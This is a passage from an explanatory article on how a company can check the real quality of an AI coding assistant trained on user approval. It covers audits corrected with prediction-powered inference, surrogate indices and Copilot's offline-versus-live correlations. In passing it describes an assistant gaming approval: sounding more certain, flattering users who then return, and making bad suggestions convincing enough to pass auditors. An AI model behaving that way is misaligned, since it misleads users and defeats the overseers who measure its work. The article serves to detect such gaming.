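If the company chose the audited suggestions at random, the estimate is right on average no matter how biased the ratings are. The 19 points also directly measure the gap between approval and quality, so a company can look for drift by recalculating them for each version.

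The ratings can still make the estimate less precise. The 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(Var(rating − quality)/200 + Var(rating)/10,000)

compared with 1.96 × √(Var(quality)/200) for the audits alone. If ratings and quality are uncorrelated, the variance of their difference is the sum of their variances, which is 0.228 + 0.248, or 0.476. The margin is then about 10 points, while the audits alone would give about 7. The correction has added all the randomness of the ratings and no information about quality.

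Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by giving the ratings an adjustable weight, λ:

estimated quality = average audited quality + λ × (average rating of the unaudited suggestions − average rating of the audited ones)

With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it ignores the ratings. The most precise estimate comes from

λ = Cov(rating, quality) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(rating))

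where n is the number of audited suggestions, N the number of unaudited ones, and Cov, the covariance, measures how far ratings and quality rise and fall together. The table compares two invented cases. Each has the same averages as before, with 130 approved suggestions among the 200 audited ones.

| | Audits alone | Full weight (λ = 1) | Tuned weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings uninformative: 60 of 130 approved and 32 of 70 other suggestions helped | 46% ± 6.9 | 45% ± 9.6 | 46% ± 6.9 |
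| Ratings informative: 88 of 130 approved and 4 of 70 other suggestions helped | 46% ± 6.9 | 45% ± 6.2 | 45.4% ± 5.6 |

In the second case, the tuned estimate from 200 audits is about as precise as an estimate from 300 audits alone. At full weight, the ratings improve precision only if their correlation with quality is above about one half. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate is right on average for any weight fixed in advance. A company would normally calculate the weight, λ, from the same 200 audits, which is safe with large samples but adds some error with very small ones.

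A company can use the weight λ to detect a kind of drift that doesn't change the average gap. The gap is 19 points in both rows of the table, but λ is close to zero in the first and about 0.6 in the second. If λ fell from 0.6 to near zero between versions, the company would know that ratings no longer distinguished good suggestions from bad ones.

The method assumes that the audited and unaudited suggestions come from the same source, so last month's audits can't correct the ratings of a new version of the AI. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most related methods also assume that earlier results don't influence which suggestions get audited. A company that audits wherever the last results looked worst needs one of the newer methods that don't make this assumption.

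Even with better estimates of quality, the assistant will go on making whatever suggestions won approval unless the company changes it. The company can return to an older version, give ratings less weight in training, or use audited outcomes as the target of an outer loop. If it trains on audits, it should set aside other audits only for testing, because a model can learn to please auditors too.

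### Predicting outcomes that take months

Some outcomes arrive too late even for an audit. Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang developed the surrogate index, which uses early signals to predict a late outcome. A company first fits a predictive model to old records that contain both, such as users' reactions to code and whether that code still worked six months later. In a new experiment, the company applies the model to each group's early signals and compares the average predictions.

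Suppose that in the old records, 80% of approved suggestions and 20% of the others turned out well. If users approve 50% of the old version's suggestions, the index is 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 20, or 50%. If they approve 65% of the new version's, the index is 59%, so the new version looks 9 points better.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists the three assumptions behind this calculation:

- The experiment's groups are comparable, apart from known differences that the analysis adjusts for.
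- Once we know the early signals and those differences, knowing which version someone used tells us nothing more about the outcome. This is the surrogacy assumption.
- The early signals predict the outcome in the same way in the old records and in the new experiment.

Training on approval can break the last two. If the new version gained some of its approvals by sounding more certain, perhaps only 60% of its approved suggestions turn out well. The true figure is then 0.65 × 60 + 0.35 × 20, or 46%, which is 4 points worse than the old version instead of 9 points better. Statisticians call it the surrogate paradox when a change improves the early signal but makes the real outcome worse.

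Sigerson and colleagues give an example of this without AI. A platform might find that people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, and then send everyone a notification every 7 days. Activity on day 7 rises, but it no longer predicts activity on day 60 as it used to.

Checking the assumptions once is not enough. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) explains that conditions confirmed in one study protect the next one only if the relation between signal and outcome stays exactly the same, which is unlikely. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) simulates a case in which surrogacy holds within the current experiment, but an index fitted to older data is invalid because the relation has since changed.

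The index can work well when the relation is stable. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), estimates based on an index soon became indistinguishable from those based on revenue over 18 months. Targeting based on the first months' revenue alone did not detectably improve on the existing policy. But Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, in which several methods that relied on ordinary records gave biased estimates, sometimes with the wrong sign. They conclude that a company can't validate an index without running some long experiments.

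The company also has to choose the right late outcome. If the index predicts who will still use the assistant in six months, it may give flattering answers higher scores, since people in the experiments on personal advice were more willing to return to the chatbot that agreed with them.

### Whether offline scores match live results

A company could catch problems earlier if tests run before release predicted what happens afterwards. Microsoft checked this with 20 candidate models for Copilot that had each completed a live experiment, comparing scores on five offline tests with changes in users' behaviour. It analysed the project's two phases separately, so nearly every comparison included just 8 to 10 experiments.

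Two of the tests use recorded editing sessions. Simulation Tests score a model's suggestions against examples that people have labelled. In the Pseudo-Online Evaluation, an AI judge assesses each suggestion in the light of how a user reacted to an earlier one in the same situation. A third test measures how accurately a model fills in missing code. These are some of the rank correlations:

| Offline score | Change in live use | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
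|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation Tests, total | Accepted suggestions | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Simulation Tests, total | Dismissed suggestions | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Pseudo-Online, acceptances per rejection | Dismissed suggestions | −0.71 | −0.45 |
| Pseudo-Online, acceptances per rejection | Characters kept after five minutes | 0.10 | −0.24 |
| Accuracy on missing code | Characters kept after five minutes | 0.22 | 0.36 |

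Models with higher Simulation Tests scores tended to have more dismissals, probably because they made more suggestions of every kind. The Pseudo-Online Evaluation was more promising because better scores went with fewer dismissals in both phases. But none of the correlations was statistically significant after Microsoft adjusted for how many it had tested. The Pseudo-Online correlation in the second phase was −0.45, with a 95% interval from −0.92 to 0.34.

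The correlations also call for caution because the candidates were related to one another and the experiments had different comparison models and software settings. The team had stopped four further experiments early, mostly because of clear problems, and leaving out the worst models can hide a real connection. Microsoft therefore treats the correlations as ideas to test and doesn't claim that the offline scores predict live results.

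Even if an offline test correlated perfectly with the live measures, this wouldn't show that the test measures true quality, because the live measures count what users accept, dismiss and keep. A user survey was also inconclusive. Microsoft asked about 200 of the most active users in an internal trial of the final model about its quality, and 22 of the 25 who replied had noticed no difference from earlier weeks.

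### What each check can miss

| Check | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random audits of each version | A growing gap between approval and quality | Small changes, and errors that auditors share with users |
| A fixed set of requests | A model that has become worse at the same tasks | New kinds of request and changes in users |
| A long randomised holdout | Users who changed or left | Harm that both models cause equally |
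| Ratings corrected by audits | The same as audits, with a smaller margin of error | The same errors as the auditors |
| A surrogate index | Slow effects, before they arrive | New ways of raising the early signals |
| Hands-on testing | Faults that nobody thought to measure | Rare faults and gradual changes |

Hands-on testing belongs in the table because it can catch problems that other tests miss. While developing Copilot's new model, Microsoft's staff noticed that it sometimes put correct code in the wrong place, often a line or more away. Neither the offline tests nor the live experiments had shown the problem. The team built a small test from such failures and used it to screen later versions. OpenAI also promised to give hands-on testing more weight after its testers' unease about GPT-4o proved justified.

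None of these checks helps much if the auditors make the same mistakes as the users. Suppose that auditors recognise every suggestion that helped, but also pass a share m of those that did not. If q is true quality, then

audited quality = q + m × (1 − q)

If q is 60% and auditors pass 10% of the bad suggestions, audited quality is 64%. If training then makes bad suggestions more convincing, so that q falls to 50% and auditors pass 28% of the bad ones, audited quality is still 64%. More audits would only make the company more confident that nothing had changed, and the prediction-powered correction would adjust the ratings towards the same wrong figure.

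AI judges can have this problem too. Microsoft used the same general-purpose model as a judge when filtering Copilot's training data, calculating rewards and running several of the offline tests, so a mistake in its judgement could affect all three.

The best remedy is to give auditors information that users lack, such as a product's specifications, the results of hidden tests or a record of what happened later. A company can also estimate m by planting suggestions with known faults among those its auditors review. If the auditors pass 28 of 100 planted faults, true quality is (0.64 − 0.28)/(1 − 0.28), or 50%, which reveals the hidden decline. This works only if the planted faults are as convincing as the assistant's own, and the company can plant only the kinds of fault it knows about.
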